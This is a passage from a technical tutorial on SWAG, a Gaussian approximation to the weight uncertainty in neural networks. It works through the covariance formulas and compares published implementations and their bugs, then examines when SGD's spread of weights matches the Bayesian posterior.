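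$$\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the diagonal part and halving gives the SWAG covariance:

$$\frac12\left[\begin{pmatrix} 0.667 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.667 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.833 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 3.833 \end{pmatrix}$$

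The ordinary sample covariance of the three snapshots is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

SWAG's variances are close to these, but its covariance between the two weights is half as large. The correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.28.

The pseudocode that Maddox and colleagues published differs slightly from their formulas because, like the 2018 SWA algorithm, it also includes the starting weights of the averaging phase in its averages. If those weights were (2, −2), the mean in the example would become (2, 1) and the variance of the second weight would rise from 3.83 to 9.

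### What each part misses

A diagonal covariance leaves out correlations between weights. For the tilted valley in the background section, it had the same variance across the valley as along it. In a large network the error is much greater. If each of 25 million weights has variance $v$, the diagonal Gaussian has variance $v$ in every direction. But 140 snapshots differ from their mean in at most 139 directions, so those directions share a total variance of 25 million $v$, an average of about 180,000 $v$ each. Along the path that SGD took, the diagonal Gaussian's standard deviation is typically about 420 times too small.

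In a 164-layer image network, Maddox and colleagues found that the diagonal version of SWAG had almost no variance along the main directions of the SWAG covariance.

The low-rank part has the opposite fault, because on its own, with $K = 20$, it would let sampled networks differ from the mean in only 20 directions out of 25 million. When the two parts have the same total variance, half of a sample's expected squared distance from the mean comes from movement along the directions of recent training, and the other half comes from independent noise in each weight.

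In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-100, adding the low-rank part lowered the NLL of all three networks tested but hardly changed their accuracy. The NLL fell from 1.016 to 0.948 for VGG-16, from 0.684 to 0.660 for the 164-layer network, and from 0.615 to 0.608 for a Wide ResNet. On CIFAR-10, the diagonal version was slightly better for the Wide ResNet, with an NLL of 0.108 against 0.112 with the low-rank part.

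### Why the deviations use the running mean

The final mean isn't known until training ends, so Maddox and colleagues subtract the running mean of the snapshots so far. This makes early deviations too small, because the running mean includes the snapshot it is subtracted from. If the snapshots are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected square of the $n$-th deviation is $(1 - 1/n)\,\sigma^2$, which is 50% too small at the second snapshot and 1% too small at the hundredth.

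An exact correction exists for a run that keeps all its deviations. Multiplying the $n$-th term of $DD^\top$ by $n/(n-1)$ and dividing the total by $T-1$ gives the ordinary sample covariance. In the example,

$$\frac12\left[\,2\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac32\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Drift causes a bigger problem because measuring deviations from the running mean mixes steady progress into the uncertainty estimate. If a weight increases by 1 between snapshots, from 1 to 140, the running mean lags far behind. The last 20 deviations then lie between 60 and 69.5, and the low-rank part assigns the weight a variance of about 4,420. The diagonal part gives 1,633. Around their own mean, the last 20 snapshots have a variance of only 35.

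Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, subtract the mean of the last $K$ snapshots instead. This takes no more memory, since one can store the last $K$ snapshots themselves and subtract either their mean or the final SWA mean at the end. The choice matters little if SGD has settled and $K$ is 20 or more. A large difference between the versions is a sign that the weights are still drifting and that the averaging phase started too early.

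### Drawing a network and making a prediction

Sampling never requires the full covariance matrix. Let $z_1$ be a list of $d$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, one per weight, and let $z_2$ be a list of $K$ more. A sampled network has weights

$$\tilde w = \bar w + \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}\,z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,D\,z_2$$

The first random term has covariance $\tfrac12\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ and the second has covariance $\tfrac12\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}$. Because $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent, these add up to the SWAG covariance, $\tfrac12(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}})$.

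In the two-weight example, suppose the draws are $z_1 = (0.5, -1)$ and $z_2 = (1.2, 0.3)$. The square roots of the diagonal variances are 0.816 and 1.633, so the first term is (0.289, −1.155). The second mixes the stored deviations:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left[1.2\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.3\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.849 \\ 1.273 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding both to the mean (2, 2) gives the sampled weights (3.14, 2.12).

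If the network has batch-normalisation layers, each sample needs its own pass through training data to recompute those layers' statistics, as the SWA network does. Maddox and colleagues found that skipping this step made the NLL of a Wide ResNet clearly worse. On ImageNet, they saved time by using a random tenth of the training images for each sample. Jordahn and colleagues avoided the extra passes by building their image networks with a kind of normalisation that doesn't depend on the batch.

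To classify an input, we run it through $S$ sampled networks and average their probabilities rather than their raw scores. Suppose two networks give "cat" raw scores of 4 and −2, which correspond to probabilities of 0.98 and 0.12. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.55. Averaging the scores first gives 1, or a probability of 0.73, which hides much of the disagreement.

For a network that predicts a number together with a variance for the noise in the data, the total variance has two parts. Willow, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing*, use this rule to predict the energies of groups of atoms:

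$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\sigma_s^2 + \mu_s^2\right) - \mu_*^2$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the mean and variance from sample $s$, and $\mu_*$ is the average of the means. If two sampled networks predict means of 10 and 12, each with a variance of 1, the combined prediction has a mean of 11 and a variance of 2. Half of that variance comes from noise in the data and half from the difference between the two means.

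#### Calculating the density

Some uses of SWAG need the probability density of given weights as well as samples. One is a 2022 method by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, which fits SWAG on one dataset and uses the result as a prior for training on another. The density involves the inverse and the determinant of a $d \times d$ matrix, but *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2025) applies standard identities that avoid ever storing that matrix. With $A = \tfrac12\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ and $U = D/\sqrt{2(K-1)}$, the determinant is

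$$\det\left(A + UU^\top\right) = \det(A)\,\det\left(I_K + U^\top A^{-1}U\right)$$

The first factor is a product of $d$ numbers, and the second needs only a $K \times K$ matrix. In the example, the factors are 0.444 and 6.625, and their product is 2.944, which matches the determinant calculated directly. The identity works only if every diagonal variance is positive.

### Memory and computing time

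SWAG stores the mean, the mean of the squares and $K$ deviations, which makes $K + 2$ vectors the size of the network. For 25 million weights of four bytes each, one vector takes 100 megabytes, so SWAG with $K = 20$ needs 2.2 gigabytes. SWAG-Diagonal, which stores no deviations, needs 0.2 gigabytes. None of these vectors have to be in GPU memory, because training uses them only when taking a snapshot. The added training time is negligible.

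Fitting the Gaussian to only some of the weights saves memory. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) applies SWAG to one small square matrix per adapted layer. For a hundred 16-by-16 matrices, the $K + 2$ vectors would take up just over 2 megabytes. The sampled networks differ only in those matrices, so they don't reflect uncertainty about the other weights.

Drawing one network from the Gaussian takes about $Kd$ multiplications, or 500 million in the 25-million-weight example. Prediction takes more computation, because every input needs $S$ forward passes instead of one. With $S = 30$, a task that takes an hour with the SWA network takes 30 hours on the same hardware, although the passes are independent and can run in parallel.

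The normalisation passes for thirty samples, each through the whole training set, also require 30 epochs of forward computation. It therefore makes sense to draw the $S$ networks once, compute their statistics and save them, instead of drawing new networks for every input. Thirty saved networks take 3 gigabytes, and one can then delete the deviation matrix unless more samples might be needed.

### Choosing T, K and S

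The number of snapshots $T$ affects how accurately the mean and the diagonal variances are estimated, $K$ sets how many directions the low-rank part covers, and $S$ affects the random error in the predictions. Published experiments have used quite different values.

| Experiment | Snapshots $T$ | Rank $K$ | Samples $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddox and colleagues, CIFAR | 140 | 20 | 30 |
| Maddox and colleagues, ImageNet | 40 | 20 | 30 |
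| Jordahn and colleagues, most networks | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Jordahn and colleagues, largest image network | 25 | 25 | 200 |

If the $T$ snapshots are independent, the estimated standard deviation of a weight has a typical relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(T-1)}$, which is 16% for 20 snapshots and 6% for 140. The error is larger in flat directions, where snapshots are strongly correlated, and only a longer averaging phase reduces it much.

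Very small datasets can prevent a usable fit. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) fitted SWAG 50 times on random subsets of five regression datasets. It counted a fit as failed if the loss became undefined or the run collected fewer than two snapshots. With 30 training examples, between 58% and 88% of the fits succeeded, depending on the dataset. With 200 examples, at least 94% succeeded on each of the four datasets large enough to test. Successful fits on small datasets still varied a lot between runs.

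The rank $K$ must be at least 2, because the formula divides by $K - 1$, and it can't usefully exceed $T$. In 2019, Maddox and colleagues compared ranks of 20 and 140 on a 56-layer image network and found that 20 was enough to match the accuracy of SWA.

More recent evidence comes from Nasution, Elliot and Allmendinger (2026), in *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis*. They used SWAG to sample networks that generate artificial census and survey records, and scored how well the records preserved the statistics of the real data. When they picked settings by this score alone, the average gains over the ordinary generator were as follows, in per cent:

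| Rank | First training loss | Second training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal only | 4.63 | 3.63 |
| 30 | 6.18 | 5.73 |
| 100 | 6.53 | 6.08 |
| 150 | 6.46 | 6.95 |

Most of the benefit of the low-rank part came from the first 30 deviations. Keeping 150 instead of 30 took almost five times the memory and added 0.3 points with one loss and 1.2 with the other. A rank of 20 or 30 is therefore a reasonable start, and a higher rank is worth testing on held-out data if memory allows.

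**Samples.** The error of an average over $S$ samples shrinks like $1/\sqrt S$, but the harm to NLL shrinks faster. Let the probability of the correct answer have mean $p$ and variance $\tau^2$ across sampled networks, and let $\hat p$ be its average over $S$ of them. Then

$$\mathbb E\left[-\log \hat p\,\right] \approx -\log p + \frac{\tau^2}{2Sp^2}$$

For $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.2$, the penalty is 0.056 with one sample, 0.019 with three and 0.002 with thirty. A single sampled network is usually worse than the SWA network because sampling puts back some of the noise that weight averaging removed. The benefit comes only from averaging the predictions of several sampled networks.

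This fits what Maddox and colleagues measured on a Wide ResNet in 2019, where about three samples matched SWA's NLL and about 30 gave stable accuracy. Jordahn and colleagues found that 200 samples were enough even when spread over 20 separately trained SWAG fits, ten per fit. For a single fit, 30 is a good default. If prediction time is limited, one can plot the validation NLL against $S$ and choose the value where it levels off.

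Networks that generate data are an exception. When Nasution and colleagues averaged the outputs of more sampled generators, the records generally became less useful and revealed more about real people. Probabilities can be averaged sensibly, but one generator might produce a person aged 20 and another a person aged 60, and the average of those records describes neither. The group recommends using one or two sampled generators for each batch of records and drawing new ones for the next batch.

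### Differences between implementations

Several published versions of SWAG use a different covariance. The table applies some of them to the three example snapshots with $K = 2$.

| Version | Variance, first weight | Variance, second weight | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddox and colleagues | 0.83 | 3.83 | 0.5 |
| Deviations from the mean of the last $K$ | 0.58 | 2.33 | −0.5 |
| Deviations from the mean before its update | 2.33 | 7.83 | 2 |
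| Only the diagonal part halved | 1.33 | 6.33 | 1 |
| Neither part halved | 1.67 | 7.67 | 1 |

The first three versions become much more alike with dozens of snapshots, but the last two don't. Willow and colleagues print a formula that halves only the diagonal part, which keeps the full covariance between weights but makes the variances about one and a half times too large. The formula in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* leaves out the division by $K - 1$. That makes no difference at $K = 2$, but at $K = 20$ it makes the low-rank part 19 times too large. Either formula may be a misprint that wasn't used in the experiments, but anyone who copies it will get a different method.

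Nasution and colleagues describe replacing the oldest deviation with the newest once the matrix is full. Their pseudocode, however, deletes the oldest without adding the new one, so every second deviation from then on is lost.

The TorchUncertainty library (*Source code for torch_uncertainty.methods.swag*) sets the covariance scale to 1 by default, which halves neither part. Setting it to 0.5 restores the original formula. The library also draws a new $z_2$ for each weight tensor, usually one per layer, which removes all covariance between layers. If one layer's weights tend to grow while the next layer's shrink, the samples won't reproduce that pattern. The YAMLE library uses one $z_2$ for the whole network, as in the original formula.

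lightning-uq-box's *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.swag* halves both parts and uses one $z_2$ for all layers, but it computes the deviations from the mean before updating it. The code also starts the running mean from a copy of the network's weights instead of zero, then adds the first snapshot. After 40 snapshots, the mean still includes an extra fortieth of those initial weights. This shifts every sampled network and can make the calculated variances negative.

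Both TorchUncertainty and lightning-uq-box divide by the maximum number of deviations minus one, even if the run collected fewer. With $K$ set to 20 and only five snapshots, they divide by 19 instead of 4, so the low-rank part is almost five times too small. The default rank is 20 in TorchUncertainty and 5 in Fortuna, a library from Amazon.

Rounding can also make the diagonal variances inaccurate, because they are small differences between much larger numbers. A weight near 1 with a standard deviation of 0.0001 has a variance of 0.00000001, which is smaller than the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed variance may be zero or negative. Libraries therefore set a minimum variance. TorchUncertainty's default minimum of 0.000001 gives every weight a standard deviation of at least 0.001 before scaling, including weights that hardly moved during training. Keeping the two running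 means in 64-bit numbers removes most of the rounding error but uses as much extra memory as two more 32-bit vectors.

The three-snapshot example is a quick test for any implementation. With both weights in one tensor and $K = 2$, 100,000 samples from the Gaussian fitted to those snapshots should have a mean and covariance within a few per cent of the values above. Repeating the test with the two weights in separate tensors checks for covariance between layers.

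## When the fitted Gaussian resembles the posterior

SWAG's covariance describes the spread of the weights SGD visited during the averaging phase. The procedure never uses the posterior, so the two match only if the noise in training spreads the weights as the posterior does. For a quadratic loss, we can calculate when this happens. Deep networks break several of the assumptions behind that calculation, yet SWAG's Gaussian still matches the shape of the loss in some directions.

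### How far SGD spreads around a minimum

Mandt and colleagues base their theory on four assumptions:

1. The noise in a batch gradient is Gaussian, with covariance $C/B$.
2. $C$ is the same everywhere SGD goes and includes some noise in every direction.
3. The steps are small enough to treat SGD as a process in continuous time.
4. SGD stays in a region where the loss is a parabola that curves upwards in every direction.

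If we measure the weights from the minimum, the gradient is $Hw$ and one step is

$$w_{t+1} = (I - \eta H)\,w_t - \eta\,\xi_t$$

where $\xi_t$ is the batch noise. As with a single weight, the covariance $\Sigma$ stays the same from step to step once SGD has settled:

$$\Sigma = (I-\eta H)\,\Sigma\,(I-\eta H) + \frac{\eta^2}{B}\,C$$

Multiplying out and dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$H\Sigma + \Sigma H - \eta H\Sigma H = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C$$

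When the steps are small (assumption 3), the term $\eta H\Sigma H$ is negligible. This leaves the equation for the stationary covariance:

$$H\Sigma + \Sigma H = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C$$

If $H$ and $C$ have the same eigenvectors, the solution has variance $\eta c/(2B\lambda)$ in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ and single-example noise of variance $c$. Momentum multiplies the covariance by $1/(1-\beta)$, which is 10 at $\beta = 0.9$, without changing its shape. The derivation also assumes that the noise in successive batches is independent, which is not true of ordinary shuffled epochs.

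### Equal noise in every direction

Near the minimum, the posterior covariance is $H^{-1}/N$. Substituting it for $\Sigma$ turns the left side of the equation into $2I/N$, so SGD reproduces the posterior only if

$$\frac{\eta}{B}\,C = \frac{2}{N}\,I$$

The gradient noise must therefore have the same variance in every direction. If it does, $\Sigma$ is proportional to $H^{-1}$ and has the right shape at any small learning rate. Equal pushes carry the weights further where the pull back to the minimum is weak. The size is also right when

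$$\eta^* = \frac{2Bd}{N\,\operatorname{tr}(C)}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(C)$ is the sum of the noise variances over all $d$ directions.

Maddox and colleagues illustrate this with the loss $(x+y)^2 + 0.05\,(x-y)^2$ and equal noise in both directions. Its curvatures are 4 and 0.2, so both the SGD iterates and the posterior should have 20 times as much variance along the valley as across it. In their simulation, the SGD iterates had the correct Gaussian shape, and adding momentum changed only the scale.

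Mandt and colleagues proved that $\eta^*$ is also the best single rate when the noise is unequal, if one judges by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from SGD's distribution to the posterior. This measure of difference heavily penalises placing weights where the posterior has little probability. For two Gaussians with the same mean it is

$$\text{KL} = \tfrac12\left(N\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma) - \log\det(NH\Sigma) - d\right)$$

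Taking the trace of the covariance equation gives $\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma) = \eta\operatorname{tr}(C)/(2B)$, while $\log\det\Sigma$ grows like $d\log\eta$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\eta$ to zero gives $\eta^*$. At this learning rate, $N\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma) = d$, so the loss is on average $d/(2N)$ above its minimum, the same as under the posterior. Choosing $\eta^*$ matches this average loss but can't correct the variance in individual directions.

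### Noise that follows the curvature

Gradient noise in a classifier differs greatly across directions. Its covariance $C$ is close to the Hessian $H$, as Huang and colleagues assumed, and $C = H$ holds exactly if the model's probabilities are correct. *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) reviews studies that found the two matrices roughly proportional in several image networks and less closely matched in a transformer.

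With $C = H$ the covariance equation has the solution

$$\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{2B}\,I$$

Sharper directions have more gradient noise but also a stronger pull back toward the minimum, and the two effects cancel. SGD therefore spreads equally in all directions, whereas the posterior is narrow in sharp directions and wide in flat ones. The ratio of SGD's variance to the posterior's is $\eta N\lambda/(2B)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ the number of training examples, $\lambda$ the curvature and $B$ the batch size. This ratio equals 1 at only one curvature.

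For example, let $C = H = \operatorname{diag}(10,\ 0.1)$, with 10,000 training examples, batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.01. The formula gives $\eta^* = 0.00396$.

| | Variance, curvature 10 | Variance, curvature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| SGD, rate 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| SGD, "optimal" rate 0.00396 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, SGD's variance is 5 times too large in the sharp direction and 20 times too small in the flat one. The "optimal" rate reduces the first error to a factor of 2 but increases the second to a factor of 50. The KL divergence falls only from 2.2 to 1.6. Matching the variance in the flat direction would require a rate of 0.2, where SGD is on the verge of diverging in the sharp direction.

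Multiplying the fitted covariance by a constant, like changing the learning rate, corrects its size but not its shape. Replacing the scalar learning rate with the matrix $\tfrac{2B}{N}C^{-1}$ corrects the shape. In the example, the rate becomes 0.002 in the sharp direction and 0.2 in the flat one, which gives exactly the posterior variances. The matrix has $d^2$ entries, so this is practical only for small models.

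Mandt and colleagues tested three versions of SGD on linear and logistic regressions with 3 to 11 input features. The table gives the estimated KL divergence from the posterior, so lower is better.

| Data | One rate | One rate per weight | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 18.7 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Protein structure | 1,000.9 | 678.4 | 1.8 |
| Skin colour | 0.471 | 0.921 | 0.005 |

The full matrix brought SGD close to the posterior on all three datasets. Setting a separate rate for each weight helped much less, and on the skin data it was worse than a single rate. But ordinary SGD was not unusually bad. Black-box variational inference, which fits a Gaussian to the posterior directly, scored 44.7 on the wine data, 478.1 on the protein data and 5.74 on the skin data.

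### Larger steps

SWAG uses a fairly high learning rate, so the term $\eta H\Sigma H$ may not be negligible. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2021) keeps this term and solves the equation exactly. When $H$ and $C$ have the same eigenvectors, the variance along each eigenvector is $2/(2-\eta\lambda)$ times the small-step value, as in the exact formula for a single weight.

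In the two-direction example, the exact variance is 5% larger than the small-step value in the sharp direction and practically the same in the flat one. If $\eta\lambda$ were 1.9, the variance would be 20 times the small-step value. The extra spread is greatest in the sharpest directions, where the posterior is narrowest, so even with equal noise the shape of SGD's distribution no longer quite matches the posterior's.

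The exact equation needs fewer assumptions than the continuous-time version. Liu and colleagues require only that the noise has a finite covariance, so it need not be Gaussian. With momentum, the variance becomes

$$\frac{\eta\,c}{B\,\lambda\,(1-\beta)\left(2-\frac{\eta\lambda}{1+\beta}\right)}$$

so a direction stays stable up to $\eta\lambda = 2(1+\beta)$, or 3.8 at $\beta = 0.9$.

Batches also differ in their curvature. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, include this in the covariance equation by giving every batch its own Hessian. For a single weight and no momentum, let the batch curvature have mean $\lambda$ and variance $v$, and let the batch noise at the minimum have variance $s^2$. If the two are uncorrelated, the stationary variance is

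$$V = \frac{\eta\,s^2}{2\lambda - \eta\,(\lambda^2 + v)}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $v = 4$, the variance becomes infinite at a learning rate of 0.4. If every batch had the same curvature, SGD would be stable up to a rate of 2. Larger batches reduce $v$, so the highest stable rate depends on batch size as well as average curvature.

Language-model training seems to run close to this limit. Meterez and colleagues took saved states of a model with 150 million weights, replaced the loss with a parabola around each state, and continued training with different learning rates and batch sizes. Most of the original settings were within a factor of two of the point where training on the parabola diverged, and with small batches, noise determined that point.

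They also saw cases where halving both the learning rate and the batch size made a stable run unstable. In theory, this change should have been safe if the variance in the original run was finite. They therefore suspect that training sometimes stays bounded in typical runs even though the variance on the parabola is infinite. A covariance estimated from such a process would keep changing as the run got longer, because rare large excursions would dominate it.

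### Shuffled epochs

Most training programs shuffle the data and then use every example once per epoch. If the weights barely move during the epoch, the batch gradients average to the full gradient, so their noise adds up to zero. Noise in one direction therefore makes noise in the opposite direction more likely later in the epoch. With $M$ batches per epoch, the gradient noise in any two batches has correlation $-1/(M-1)$.

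Kühn and Rosenow calculated what this does to SGD on a parabola. In sharp directions, the weights forget each push within a few steps, long before the opposite pushes arrive, so the variance hardly changes. In flat directions, the pushes from the whole epoch build up and mostly cancel. The dividing line between the two is at a curvature of about

$$\lambda_{\text{cross}} = \frac{3\,(1-\beta)}{\eta M}$$

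In directions whose curvature $\lambda$ is below $\lambda_{\text{cross}}$, the variance is $\lambda/\lambda_{\text{cross}}$ times what the independent-noise formula predicts. If noise is also proportional to curvature, the variance in these directions increases with curvature, while the posterior variance decreases.

In the running example, $M = 100$ and $\lambda_{\text{cross}} = 3$. The flat direction, with a curvature of 0.1, takes about 1,000 steps, or ten epochs, to relax. Shuffling reduces the variance in this direction thirtyfold.

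The timing of SWAG's snapshots makes this worse. Kühn and Rosenow's formula averages the variance over every step, but SWAG usually takes its snapshots at the ends of epochs, when the noise has cancelled most completely. Under their model without momentum, the variance in a very flat direction at those moments is about $(\eta\lambda M)^2/12$ times what it would be with independent noise.

| Noise and snapshots, rate 0.01 | Variance, curvature 10 | Variance, curvature 0.1 |
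|---|---|---|
| Independent batches | 0.000053 | 0.00005 |
| Shuffled epochs, every step | 0.000044 | 0.0000016 |
| Shuffled epochs, ends of epochs only | 0.000043 | 0.00000004 |
| Posterior | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

The variance in the flat direction is now more than 20,000 times too small. Real training is less extreme because data augmentation changes the images from one epoch to the next, so their gradients no longer cancel exactly, and because the weights usually keep drifting. But the calculation is still a good reason to take snapshots at random points within epochs when measuring their spread.

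Kühn and Rosenow checked their theory on LeNet, a small image network with about 137,000 weights. After 100 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, they recorded 20 more epochs at a constant learning rate and measured the variance along the 5,000 sharpest eigenvectors of the Hessian, after subtracting the steady drift in the weights. Below the dividing line, the variance grew as the curvature to the power 1.08, close to the predicted power of 1. Above it, the variance was roughly constant, as the theory with $C$ proportional to $H$ predicts. When they drew batches with replacement, the negative correlations disappeared.

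#### The dispute over variance and flatness

In 2021, Yu Feng and Yuhai Tu reported that SGD's weights varied more in sharp directions than in flat ones, which they called the inverse variance–flatness relation. They measured it along the principal components of the weights' path, the directions in which the recorded weights varied most.

Kühn and Rosenow argue that this choice of directions partly creates the result. They simulated SGD with 2,500 weights for 12,000 steps, giving every direction the same curvature and noise. The variances were equal along the original axes but looked very unequal along the principal components, because principal component analysis picks out the directions that happen to vary most in a finite sample.

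They then compared both methods on the first layer of LeNet, where the variance grew like the curvature to the power 1.54 along the principal components and 1.02 along the eigenvectors of the Hessian. Using principal components therefore exaggerated the relation, but it also appeared along the eigenvectors. All the curvatures in that layer were below $\lambda_{\text{cross}}$, so shuffling explains why variance rose with curvature.

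SWAG's low-rank part has a similar weakness. It estimates its main directions from a few dozen snapshots of a network with millions of weights, so some of those directions may stand out only by chance.

### The spread of averages

The covariance of an average of iterates differs from the covariance of the iterates themselves. For a long average over $n$ steps with independent batches, Mandt and colleagues derive

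$$\operatorname{Cov}(\bar w) \approx \frac{1}{nB}\,H^{-1}CH^{-1}$$

Statisticians call this a sandwich covariance because $C$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$. It extends the formula for averaging a single weight to all directions at once.

With $C = H$, the covariance of an average over $n$ steps becomes $H^{-1}/(nB)$. If each average covers $N/B$ steps, enough to process $N$ examples, its covariance is $H^{-1}/N$, the same as the posterior's. So separate averages can act as posterior samples even when the distribution of individual iterates has the wrong shape. Mandt and colleagues built a sampler on this idea, and it recovered the posterior well for a regression with ten inputs and 10,000 artificial examples.

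The sampler works only if every direction relaxes well within the averaging window, which requires $N/B$ to be much larger than the ratio of the highest curvature to the lowest. In the running example, both numbers are 100. The averages have 90% of the posterior variance in the sharp direction but only 5% in the flat one, where the window is too short for averaging to change much. The batches must also be independent, because in a shuffled epoch the noise that should give the averages their spread adds up to zero.

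Maddox and colleagues connect SWAG to the Laplace approximation through the sandwich covariance, which reduces to $H^{-1}$ (up to a scale) when the model is correct. But the sandwich theory requires averages over stretches of training, and SWAG's snapshots are single iterates at a constant learning rate, so $\Sigma$ describes the spread of those iterates rather than the sandwich covariance. They also tried estimating the covariance from such averages and saw no improvement.

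### Tests on deep networks

Maddox and colleagues tested the theory on VGG-16 and a 164-layer residual network. They first estimated the total gradient noise, $\operatorname{tr}(C)$, during training. It changed a lot early on but was nearly constant during the averaging phase. This fits the assumption of constant noise, although the total can stay the same while noise moves from one direction to another.

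They then used $\operatorname{tr}(C)$ to calculate the recommended learning rate, which was far too high for training. It was about 4 according to one passage of the paper, compared with 0.1 in practice, but the recommended rates were ten times too large according to the caption of the corresponding plot.

The formula gives too high a learning rate because it counts every weight as a direction with gradient noise. A network with 25 million weights and 50,000 training examples has noise in at most 49,999 directions, unless data augmentation adds more. Noise doesn't move SGD in the other directions, while the posterior can be as wide there as the prior allows. The formula compensates by increasing the noise in the noisy directions. At the recommended rate, the loss, including the penalty on large weights, would average $d/(2N) = 250$ above its minimum. Guessing at random among 100 classes gives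 a loss of 4.6. Maddox and colleagues suggest replacing $d$ with the number of directions that have noise, which would lower the rate.

The loss wasn't a simple bowl either. At the end of ordinary training, the Hessian of the residual network on CIFAR-100 had eigenvalues from −272 to 3,580. The loss falls in directions with negative curvature, so $H^{-1}/N$ would give a negative variance there. If the loss were exactly a parabola with a curvature of 3,580, SGD with momentum of 0.9 would diverge at any learning rate above about 0.001, yet Izmailov and colleagues ran SWA on a network of this kind at 0.05 without trouble. Either the averaging phase reaches a region with much lower curvature, or the loss stops resembling a parabola within a single step.

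*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* tests the parabola more directly, on the 150-million-weight language model. Meterez and colleagues saved the model after every 10% of training, replaced the loss with a parabola around the saved weights, and trained on the parabola for the next 10%. They left out the part of the Hessian that can produce negative curvature, because with it the parabola could decrease without limit. They then evaluated the resulting weights on the real loss.

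When the learning rate was falling, the parabola predicted the improvement in loss well late in training. At a batch size of 64, predictions starting from 80% of the way through the run stayed within 10% of the real improvement for 5.2% of the training budget, and those starting from 90% did so for 8.4%. Predictions starting from the middle of the run left that range almost immediately.

With a constant learning rate, the parabola predicted training very poorly. Meterez and colleagues suspect this is because those runs stay close to the limit of stability. This counts against the theory behind SWAG, which assumes a constant rate. However, the experiment used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and tested predictions of the loss rather than of the weights' spread, so we can't tell from it how good a SWAG fit to this model would be.

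Maddox and colleagues also compared SWAG with the loss surface and got a favourable result. For the residual network on CIFAR-100, they moved away from the SWA weights along each eigenvector of SWAG's covariance and measured the training loss, including the weight penalty. The loss rose slowly in directions where SWAG had a large variance and quickly where it had a small one. In the planes through the first and second eigenvectors and through the third and fourth, the loss contours lined up well with the Gaussian. Other combinations of network and dataset gave similar plots.

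This is good evidence that SWAG gets the relative widths right in the directions where the snapshots varied most. It is weak evidence about the absolute widths, because the posterior depends on the loss multiplied by $N$, and a plot of the loss looks the same whatever $N$ is. The plot also leaves out nearly all directions in weight space. Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in a random direction, which is almost perpendicular to SGD's path.

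### Why the widths can match anyway

On a parabola with realistic noise, SGD's variance should be equal in all directions or larger in the sharper ones, but in the plots it is smaller in the sharper ones. Two differences between the theory and a real averaging phase could explain this.

One is drift, the steady motion of the weights during training. Kühn and Rosenow subtracted it and studied only 20 epochs. They warn that over longer periods the drift changes, which can make the variance in flat directions larger than their theory predicts. SWAG's CIFAR runs lasted 140 epochs, and its covariance includes the drift. SGD can travel far only where the loss stays low, so drift produces large variances in flat directions. But the size of those variances depends on the length of training as well as on the posterior.

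The shape of the basin can also make the fitted Gaussian resemble the posterior. Suppose the loss is flat between $-a$ and $a$ and rises steeply outside. If SGD has the same noise everywhere in the flat region, its iterates eventually spread uniformly across it, with a variance of $a^2/3$. The posterior is also uniform there, so its variance is the same. With $a = 1$ in one direction and $a = 10$ in another, both distributions have variances of about 0.33 and 33 in those directions.

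In this basin, the learning rate and the strength of the noise hardly affect the final spread, as long as the steps are small compared with $a$. SGD's iterates match the posterior in both shape and size, even though the parabola theory doesn't apply. The wide, flat regions with steep edges in Izmailov and colleagues' plots look somewhat like this basin. But the noise may become very weak where the network fits every example well, and crossing a wide basin can take longer than the averaging phase.

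We can't tell from the plots how much each explanation contributes. Both explanations suggest that SWAG's Gaussian is most believable as a description of where SGD could move without raising the loss much. Calling it a posterior requires more justification, especially for the size of the variances and for directions that SGD hardly explored.

### Conditions and how to check them

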